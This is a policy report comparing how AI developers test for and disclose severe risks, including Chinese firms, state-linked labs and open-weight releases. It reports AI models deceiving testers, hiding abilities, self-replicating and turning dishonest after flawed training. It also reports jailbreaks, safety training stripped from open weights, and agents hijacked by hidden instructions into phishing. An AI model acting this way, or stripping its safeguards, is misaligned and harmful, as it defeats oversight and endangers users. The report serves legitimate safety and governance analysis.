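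Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that risk indices had risen severalfold, much more than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report. Models had become much better at hacking and working independently by then, so some of the rise was probably real. But a new version can also change the tests or the scale. Scoring old and new models with the same version would separate the two effects fairly.

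The May and August findings can both be true. If refusals improved but capabilities improved faster, the risk index would rise even though developers were taking more care.

### What the monitor can miss

Concordia's biggest advantage over the AI Safety Index is that it gives every model the same tests, so a developer can't improve its score by answering a survey or writing a longer report. But the results don't show what the developer did before release.

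The results also depend on the choice of test. In the first report, the top score was 88 for knowledge about cyberattacks but only 40 on a set of practical hacking challenges. The knowledge score alone would have made models seem much closer to being expert hackers.

The monitor's treatment of loss of control is more debatable. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model might misrepresent what it can do or has done. That is reasonable, but a model could answer honestly in a test and still evade its operators when working on its own for several hours.

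Comparisons of open and closed models are the hardest to interpret. A safety score describes a model with its original safeguards, which someone who has downloaded the weights can remove. Two models with the same score may therefore pose different risks if only one is open. Since Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, the monitor may understate the risk from Chinese models in particular.

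### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams and procedures for managing risk, test their models before release, protect data, secure their software and hardware, be more open about their safety measures, and support research on advanced risks.

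Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the Carnegie researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers. But the Chinese text leaves out the Seoul commitments' most demanding parts. Companies don't have to define a level of risk they would refuse to accept, publish a framework by a certain date, or stop development if they can't make a model safe enough. They could therefore keep every promise without telling the public what would make them cancel a release.

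The alliance has close links to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the pledges the "CAICT commitments". In July 2025, companies reaffirmed the pledges in a slightly wider form that put more emphasis on preventing severe risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek did not take part in this second round. According to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26*, 13 companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents under the alliance in February 2026.

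It is hard to tell whether the signatories have kept their promise to test, but they have published few results, which suggests that their promise to be more open has had little effect so far.

### What Chinese law makes companies test

A company must assess a chatbot's security and file the chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. Testing before launch is therefore compulsory in China, unlike in most of the United States, but the required tests mostly concern content.

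TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued technical requirements in 2024. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The requirements list 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and people's rights.

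These tests are useful, but they check only whether a model refuses questions the developer has already thought of, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. A model can do well on them and still be vulnerable to a simple jailbreak.

Newer binding rules also mainly cover particular uses of AI. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026. China's revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but created no new duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

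Official guidance has gone further. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warned that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this an important acknowledgement but found the proposed countermeasure unsatisfying because it did little more than call for better assessment of how security flaws spread. Version 3.0, which TC260 prepared under the supervision of China's internet regulator, followed on 14 September 2026. According to Arab48, it warns that models might acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, and hide their abilities. It also discusses how an agent with access to files and networks could act beyond its intended limits.

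According to SemiAnalysis, Version 3.0 still doesn't impose mandatory duties tied to a model's capabilities, a gap the Future of Life Institute had found in mid-2026. Chinese companies now have clearer official warnings about loss of control, but no clear legal obligation to test for it.

Technical standards, which Chinese companies widely follow, could change this. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The committee's priorities for the year included agents, safeguards, data protection and AI companions, but not tests for biological or chemical weapons.

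### Do Chinese companies test less, or tell only the state?

The lack of published tests may mean that Chinese companies test less for severe dangers, or that they test and report the results to officials instead of the public.

Chinese rules make the second explanation credible. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but don't have to tell the public. Colville describes how Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed it and announced that future findings would go through state databases. A reader who saw only the final result would have underestimated Z.ai's willingness to publish. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the consultant Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously, but she expects it not to share what happened after a major incident.

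CAICT's assessments are the best evidence that China has a testing system outsiders can't fully see. Chinese companies can register for them, as *ChinAI #351* explains, and a good score may help a company win customers. CAICT's first benchmark, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, and for the safety of agents and of AI in sectors such as energy and finance.

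CAICT's tests have been narrower than its plans. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. Concordia could not tell when CAICT would test the full range of severe risks and publish the results.

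CAICT also keeps the developers anonymous. An outsider can learn that many products have a problem, but not whether Alibaba's is better than Tencent's. Customers therefore can't use the results to choose a safer product, and developers that do poorly suffer little embarrassment.

CAICT's published results don't suggest that companies have quietly solved the problem. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In a separate report, CAICT recognised the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but gave that risk medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. If companies take their lead from CAICT, many probably don't treat loss of control as urgent either.

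China also lacks a close equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, describes itself as the country's counterpart to such institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and didn't appear to be set up to test models. Independent groups also lack funding, so Chinese companies have fewer obvious sources of outside testing. This may help explain why Z.ai commissioned none, although companies can also hire commercial or foreign testers.

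Outside tests have also found weak safeguards. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. This took about five minutes, while the UK institute had reported that some models took up to seven hours to break. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that in 2026 the UK institute got past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards just by asking again.

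The China Media Project's tests were informal, and its criticisms aren't entirely independent of ASPI's, because Colville worked there before joining ASPI. But DeepSeek's own figures and CAICT's results also support these criticisms, and neither comes from a critic of China.

Other criticism concerns the Chinese state more than the developers. The China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's political goals shape what officials mean by AI safety, and that parts of this approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. *How China Sees AI Safety* also warns that these goals limit what individual companies and scientists can do. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a US think tank, treats powerful Chinese open-weight models as a growing threat to American national security. That argument makes testing more important, but it doesn't show how much testing takes place.

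Official approval also does not necessarily mean that a model was tested. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, the researcher Graham Webster infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may have seen detailed test results, or they may have thought the economic and diplomatic benefits outweighed the risk.

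The explanation that companies report to the state is convincing for political content and security incidents, where the law requires such reports. It is less convincing for biological weapons and loss of control, where no binding rule requires companies to test and the main state-backed tester has published little. It seems more likely that most Chinese companies do less of this testing than the leading American ones, though some have probably done more than they have published. Concordia's newsletter has since reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 and limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks, which suggests that at least some companies now assess these dangers.

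Shanghai AI Laboratory has published both a framework for managing severe risks and the results of its tests for them, so Chinese law doesn't by itself prevent a developer from publishing such information.

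## How do government-owned and publicly funded developers handle safety?

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published results from testing 31 AI models for severe dangers, but none of the models was its own. It has still published far more test results than the three other developers with clear government ties. G42 has a detailed safety framework but gave no dangerous-capability results in its first transparency report. The Apertus project is unusually open about its training data. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) had not published a safety framework by December 2025.

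The AI Safety Index grades no government-owned developer, mainly because the Future of Life Institute looks for companies with the strongest models. METR's list of frameworks covers G42 and TII but doesn't grade them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the developers' own documents. These cover different topics, so if a document leaves out a topic, that may only mean the developer chose to write about something else.

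### G42: a full framework without results

The United Arab Emirates' national security adviser chairs G42, which announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Seoul deadline (G42, 2025). METR and SaferAI advised on the framework.

G42's framework covers two dangers. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only an introductory background in biology develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that would do much more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate attacks that cause critical damage. G42 has been inconsistent about a third danger, autonomous operation. Its website describes this as a possible future addition, but its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists autonomous decision-making among the risks that already have thresholds.

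As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 applies stricter safeguards on two scales of four levels each. One scale covers safeguards against misuse, with monitoring and prompt filtering at level 2 and phased rollouts at level 3. The other covers security against theft of the model's weights. G42 considers open release only at the lowest security level, for models with minimal hazardous abilities. Level 2 security should make theft by criminals or state-sponsored groups highly unlikely. Levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart in the descriptions METR quotes, since both require security that withstands determined, state-supported attempts to steal the weights.

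If G42 follows these rules, it must assess every model before releasing the weights. The transparency report contains no such assessment of G42's open-weight Jais models, some of which are older than the framework.

G42's framework compares well with those of much larger companies. It is one of only six that had all nine elements in METR's comparison. METR had helped G42 with the framework, so it was partly checking its own advice, but anyone can check the document's contents.

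The oversight arrangements are weaker. According to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, the board that oversees the framework began with four members, all G42 executives or staff. Andrew Jackson, G42's chief responsible AI officer, led it. Intelligent CIO Middle East reports that the chief responsible AI officer was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company behind Jais, so the same person was responsible for building models and overseeing their safety.

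By October 2025, G42 had described a larger structure, in which a review committee assesses AI projects before development and before deployment, and can halt a project in extreme cases. A separate committee handles frontier models and sensitive uses. An executive council, which gets its authority from the chief executive, oversees both committees. G42 wrote that the council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it hadn't yet started work. Business leaders can apply in advance for exceptions to the company's responsible AI policy. Employees and outsiders can report concerns through an anonymous hotline run by another company.

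G42 had promised a transparency report and yearly external reviews. It published the report after eight months, but said there that it "will conduct" the external audits. The first year hadn't ended, so the first review was not yet overdue.

G42 requires testers to attack its models by hand and with automated tools. It also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform for measuring models' cyber, chemical and biological risks, but the transparency report gives no results from it and describes no dangerous-capability test of a named model. G42 was still adding safety information to its model cards. Readers can find out who can stop a model, but not how close any model has come to a threshold.

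### Shanghai AI Laboratory: thorough tests of other people's models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a publicly funded institute, wrote its safety framework with Concordia AI. For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The lab sets the lines by considering where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

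The lab's first set of results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered 18 models and seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical weapons, the lab couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed study.

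*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas with tests of 13 newer models. In one cyber test, models had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. They solved easy and medium challenges quickly, but failed those that needed long planning and seldom recovered from their own errors. In another experiment, a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas if 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed.

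The lab also tested remedies. With one training method, persuasion shifted models' opinions by up to 62% less. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against unsafe habits they had picked up from their own memory and tools.

The update did not return to the question of biological and chemical weapons, the most worrying one left open in 2025. Its overview table also no longer shows which zone the models fall into, so readers can't easily see whether the newer models have moved closer to a red line.

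Unlike CAICT, the lab names every model it tests, including those from Alibaba, ByteDance, OpenAI and Anthropic.

But the lab ran these tests on models that other developers had already released, such as Claude and Qwen. Neither report covers the lab's own Intern models, so they don't show how it treats those before release, although it may have tested them separately. Those are also the only models it can suspend for crossing a red line. The omission matters most for chemistry and biology, because the lab trained Intern-S1, released in July 2025, heavily on scientific data, and the model can plan how to synthesise chemical compounds.

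### Apertus and TII

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models trained only on openly available data. The team excluded web pages whose owners had asked that they not be collected for AI training, including pages gathered before the owners asked. It filtered out toxic text and personal information. It also left some words out of the training calculation, which makes a model less likely to repeat documents word for word.

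The team published its code for preparing the data and training the models, along with intermediate versions of the models. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct the training data and search it for, say, papers on dangerous viruses. Leading companies keep this information secret. Outsiders would still need to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, because they can't tell from the training data alone what a model can do. A model might combine harmless sources into dangerous advice.

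TII, the Abu Dhabi government institute that makes the Falcon models, signed the Seoul commitments, but METR still listed it as having no safety framework ten months after the deadline. TII may well test its models, but without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell which results would lead it to hold a model back.

The table compares the four developers on the three kinds of conduct.

| Developer | Government's role | Tests of its own models for severe dangers | Main safety disclosures | Release caution |
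|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | State fund holds shares; national security adviser is chairman | Required by policy; no results in its transparency report | Safety framework and transparency report | Committee can halt projects; no known case |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public funding | None in its two risk reports | Safety framework and tests of 31 outside models | Framework requires suspension beyond a red line; no known case |
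| Apertus | Run by public universities and a national centre | None known | Training data methods, code and intermediate versions | No known case |
| TII | Government institute | None known | No framework by December 2025 | No known case |

### Are the models powerful enough to need these tests?

A developer with a weak model may have no reason to delay its release or to pay for a biological weapons evaluation. The developers of Apertus, Falcon and Jais are probably all in this position. The largest Apertus and Jais models have 70 billion parameters, and the largest in TII's Falcon-H1 family, from May 2025, has 34 billion. Kimi K2, one of the open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested, has a trillion parameters.

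Size is only a rough guide to ability. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved 20% of problems from a mathematics competition. Alibaba's QwQ, a reasoning model less than half that size, solved 70%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 87%. But Apertus, Falcon-H1 and most Jais models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models have improved greatly since then.

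Someone looking for help with a weapon could also download a much more capable model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, so releasing Apertus adds little to what an attacker can already do. An expensive evaluation of Apertus would probably reveal little of use.

This argument is a better excuse for missing tests than for a missing framework. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with preliminary tests that take few resources and a threshold for general capability. Developers need the more demanding measures only as their models become more capable. TII could adopt a policy like this without much time or money, and the Seoul commitment to publish a framework had no exception for weaker models.

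A lag in general ability is also less reassuring for specialised models. A biological design tool, which might propose new proteins, could be dangerous even if it cannot hold a conversation. G42 acknowledges in its framework that it needs new safety measures for such tools, which have been studied less. The Intern models raise a similar concern because of their scientific training, and they should not be assumed to be as far behind as Apertus or Falcon.

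For some of these developers, making safeguards work across languages may be more pressing than preventing weapons misuse. A safeguard that works in English can fail in Arabic, and G42 says existing safety tools are difficult to apply across languages and cultures. Its AraGen leaderboard scores Arabic answers on six qualities, including honesty and harmlessness. This work is useful to the people most likely to use Jais, but a comparison limited to catastrophic risks would leave it out.

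### Does public ownership make developers more careful?

One argument for public ownership is that a developer without investors has more freedom to be careful. Apertus and Shanghai AI Laboratory offer some support for this. Academic researchers publish as a normal part of their job, while a company has good commercial reasons to keep its training data secret and less reason to spend months testing its competitors' models and publishing the results.

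TII is the main counterexample, because it is the closest of the four to a government and published no framework. G42, which operates as a business, published one on time. Freedom from investors may make openness easier, but a developer's managers still have to want it. Companies also get outside help, as public institutes do. Concordia, which worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory, also wrote a framework for open-weight models with staff from the listed company Z.ai (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

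There is less evidence that these developers are more careful before a release, when care matters most. None of the four is known to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation of its own model and then changed a release because of it. Their models may not have given them a reason to. A fair test would need a state-owned developer with a model near the frontier.

### Does it remove outside scrutiny?

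A government may not look hard for problems in its own developer. G42 recognises the UAE's AI ministry as the body responsible for oversight, but a senior official of the same government chairs the company. In China, Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, co-authored its 2026 risk report and leads a TC260 working group. He brings relevant expertise to the group, but he also helps shape standards that could apply to his own lab.

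These conflicts of interest are real, but private ownership does not guarantee independent scrutiny either, since the nine companies in the AI Safety Index lack independent reviews. The index also omits most small private developers, so leaving out state-owned developers does not give them special protection.

Because the Apertus, Falcon, Jais and Intern models are open, anyone can download and test them without the owner's consent. Outsiders can also examine how Apertus was trained. But downloading a model doesn't reveal which tests the developer skipped or who approved the release. The Future of Life Institute surveys private companies about such decisions. Extending the survey to a few state-linked developers, even without ranking them, would provide some of this information.

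### Governments can control companies they do not own

Governments can make developers they don't own test a model or stop a release. The United States ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and China requires private companies to assess their chatbots before offering them to the public. When the law requires the same test of every developer, a state-owned developer is not being more careful than its private competitors by carrying it out.

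This also affects how much credit Apertus deserves for its disclosures. The project aimed to build models that comply with the law, and its advisers included two people from the Swiss law firm Vischer. EU law requires private companies, too, to publish a summary of their training data. Apertus discloses much more than a summary, and public ownership could explain only the additional disclosure.

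## Do developers test and disclose less when they release weights?

Releasing weights doesn't always make a developer less careful. OpenAI ran an extra, demanding set of tests on its gpt-oss models because it planned to release their weights. Meta has published much more about the safety of its closed Muse Spark than about its open models. Alibaba has no known dangerous-capability tests for its open models or its closed ones. Each comparison is within one company, so ownership can't explain the differences.

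### What changes when anyone can have the weights

Developers protect a closed model by training refusals into its weights and by adding an outer layer of filters, monitoring and account bans. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported the accounts of people who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

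Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids the outer layer of safeguards and can train the model to stop refusing requests. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, from late 2024, cites a study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for $200. People who lacked the skill to do this could download versions that others had already altered. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards of an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless".

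Cappos is right about determined attackers, but many people run a model as they downloaded it, and a refusal may still stop someone who is just curious or impulsive. A refusal test on the original model therefore measures the risk from casual users but provides very little information about the risk from people willing to modify the model.

A developer can't recall copies of an open model, so its tests have to anticipate what people might do to the model, including with training methods that don't exist yet.

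### OpenAI: testing a deliberately dangerous version

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model, as released, didn't reach the "High" danger level in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI then tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it.

OpenAI researchers describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a similar model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. They also trained the model to stop refusing requests,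 which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI kept the modified versions private.

The biology version answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed an attack in OpenAI's tests on five simulated computer networks, even with hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was too.

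METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. In response, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and replaced an outdated virology test. It declined to rerun every test with stronger supporting software because it expected little improvement. The reviewers also wanted a test of laboratory procedures removed from OpenAI's danger thresholds because they considered it unrealistic, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

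This is a good level of outside scrutiny, and OpenAI published both the advice it took and the advice it rejected. But the reviewers mostly checked a method, and only SecureBio is reported to have tested the model itself. The two accounts of SecureBio's results also differ slightly. Wallace and colleagues report that the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average across four automated tests. The model card rates the model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", apparently because the card also covers longer design tasks and manual testing.

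OpenAI's other argument for the release was that gpt-oss added little to the danger from models that anyone could already download. SecureBio had found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. But before OpenAI had finished its work, the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology. It didn't give them a web browser or train them to be more dangerous, so it probably underestimated how close they were to the modified gpt-oss.

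Comparing a model with those already available makes sense for a single release, because blocking it does little good if an equally dangerous one is already out. The comparison works less well as a rule for a whole industry. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, ten releases that each add three points to a biology score raise it by thirty, although no single developer has made a significant difference. Releases by two companies that had published much less about their own testing also made OpenAI's conclusion easier to defend. However, OpenAI didn't rely on the comparison alone, since it also found that the modified model stayed below its fixed threshold.

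In ordinary use, gpt-oss-120b refused harmful requests and resisted known jailbreaks about as well as the closed o4-mini. It was worse at following its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, where users tried to trick the model into granting access that those instructions forbade, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%. This matters because companies that host an open model often rely on such instructions as a safeguard.

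OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, a protection that is harder to remove than refusals, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. Stricter filtering might work better, though it could also make the model less useful to biologists.

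OpenAI therefore tested more because the weights would be open. But the model was weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, and the company may have been willing to publish so much partly because the results were reassuring. A model that crossed the High threshold only after modification would be a harder test of its policy.

### Meta: a long report for the closed model

Meta was the most prominent American developer of open-weight models until 2025, and critics accused it of overstating its control over them. When Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, Meta replied that its usage policy forbade this, but the publication Transformer pointed out that Meta had no way to enforce the policy. Meta's researchers had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious requests up to 26% of the time, and wrote that they expected the people deploying it to add guardrails.

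Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The model card has short passages on chemical, biological and cyber risks. Meta concluded that the models didn't plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but gave no scores from its chemical and biological tests.

A year later, the closed Muse Spark came with far more information. On 8 April 2026, the day it launched the model, Meta announced a separate safety report in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, although The Decoder wrote that a full report was still to come. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and explains the decision to launch. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers an update that outside developers could connect to their own software.

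| Model | Release mode | Published safety evidence | Stated release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Open weights | Short passages in the model card | No catastrophic cyber risk found |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | Detailed report on three kinds of severe risk | Acceptable remaining risk "within Meta AI" |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 2026 | Closed | Evaluation report under the framework | Assessed under the framework |
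| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Open weights | No detailed report known | None known |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Open weights | Extra safety training; no detailed results known | Met criteria based on Meta's framework |

Meta appears to disclose less when it releases weights, but the models also differ in other ways. Llama 4 came out before Meta rebuilt its AI division and rewrote its framework. Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters, so it may not have needed the same tests. The fairest comparison is between the closed Muse Spark models and Muse Spark Open, which Arab48 reports is based on version 1.2.

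Meta judged the original Muse Spark high-risk without safeguards and moderate or lower with them, and approved it for use inside its Meta AI service. Some of those safeguards don't accompany the weights, and people who download them can undo the extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open, so the estimate without safeguards is the relevant one for the open release. Version 1.2 may have been less dangerous than the original, or Meta may have tested a modified version, as OpenAI did. Without detailed results, outsiders can't tell whether either is true or whether Meta accepted a greater risk.

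In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define safety criteria for the company's models, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta's April framework had given the board no power over deployment. These criteria could make it harder for managers to approve a model with little scrutiny, but Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect the board.

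Meta has told the public less about the abilities of one closed model than about those of an open one, so releasing weights doesn't explain everything it withholds. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* adds that Meta has published no performance data on Muse Wonder, the stronger closed model.

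### Alibaba: little published in either case

Alibaba offers a similar comparison because it releases many Qwen models openly but keeps its strongest Max models closed. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of the closed Qwen 3.5 Max for severe dangers. Alibaba's technical report on the open Qwen 3 family describes training and general ability in some detail but includes no such tests either.

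So whether Alibaba releases a model's weights seems to make little difference to what it publishes about dangerous capabilities, but it does affect what others can find out. OpenAI was able to run its biology tests on Qwen 3 Thinking, and published the results alongside those for gpt-oss. Readers can therefore learn more about this model's biological knowledge from a competitor's model card than from anything Alibaba is known to have published.

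### What the US government found in Chinese open models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. Its name changed in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

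The first evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

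CAISI's next report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (late 2025), gives results for ability and political censorship but none for safeguards. The model solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 49.5% for gpt-oss and 73.5% for GPT-5. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, it scored 50.5%, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best models, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

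The gap in safeguards looked smaller in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). None of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a software flaw and had no obviously malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards.

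Kimi K3 was the most capable of the group. Moonshot AI launched it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights on 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published joint results four days before the planned release (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). In a long simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5 (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network.

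According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting flaws in Google's browser software. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. These models achieved full control of the software in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with both exploits and offensive operations, and that its safeguards did not interfere.

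There is good reason to be careful with these results. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and described DeepSeek's side of the comparison as "adversary AI". CAISI also counted repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives among DeepSeek's shortcomings, which is a reasonable concern for users but is unrelated to biological weapons or hacking. CAISI's mandate gives it little reason to look as hard for weaknesses in American open models.

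A more technical objection is that CAISI's GLM-5.2 evaluation tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. It reached the American models through their companies' online services, which in the safeguard tests included all the filters that ordinary customers face. This is a fair way to compare what a user can get from each model, but a poor way to judge which developer trained its model better, because the American models had filters in addition to their safety training. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results.

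The same evaluation was also lenient because CAISI tested the Chinese models with their trained refusals intact. CAISI says its results show only how easily people can misuse the models through prompts alone. OpenAI tested a modified gpt-oss, which is closer to what a serious attacker would do. CAISI also limited how many steps or how much text a model could use on each task, which may understate what models can do if they need longer to reach an answer.

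Because gpt-oss is American and open-weight, comparing other models with it could help separate the effect of openness from that of the developer. In OpenAI's own tests, it resisted known jailbreaks at least 97.9% of the time, which suggests that open-weight models need not ship with weak refusals. However, CAISI doesn't break down the 8% figure in its summary by model, so that figure doesn't independently confirm this.

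### Do open developers disclose more?

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly than the AI Safety Index. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as the data and computing power used to build a model (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies submitted reports about their flagship models, and the Stanford team wrote reports for the other six, including Alibaba and DeepSeek (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

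*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) counts five companies as open, because their flagship models had open weights, and eight as closed. The open group scored higher on average, overall and in every area. But the most prominent open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, all ranked in the bottom half.

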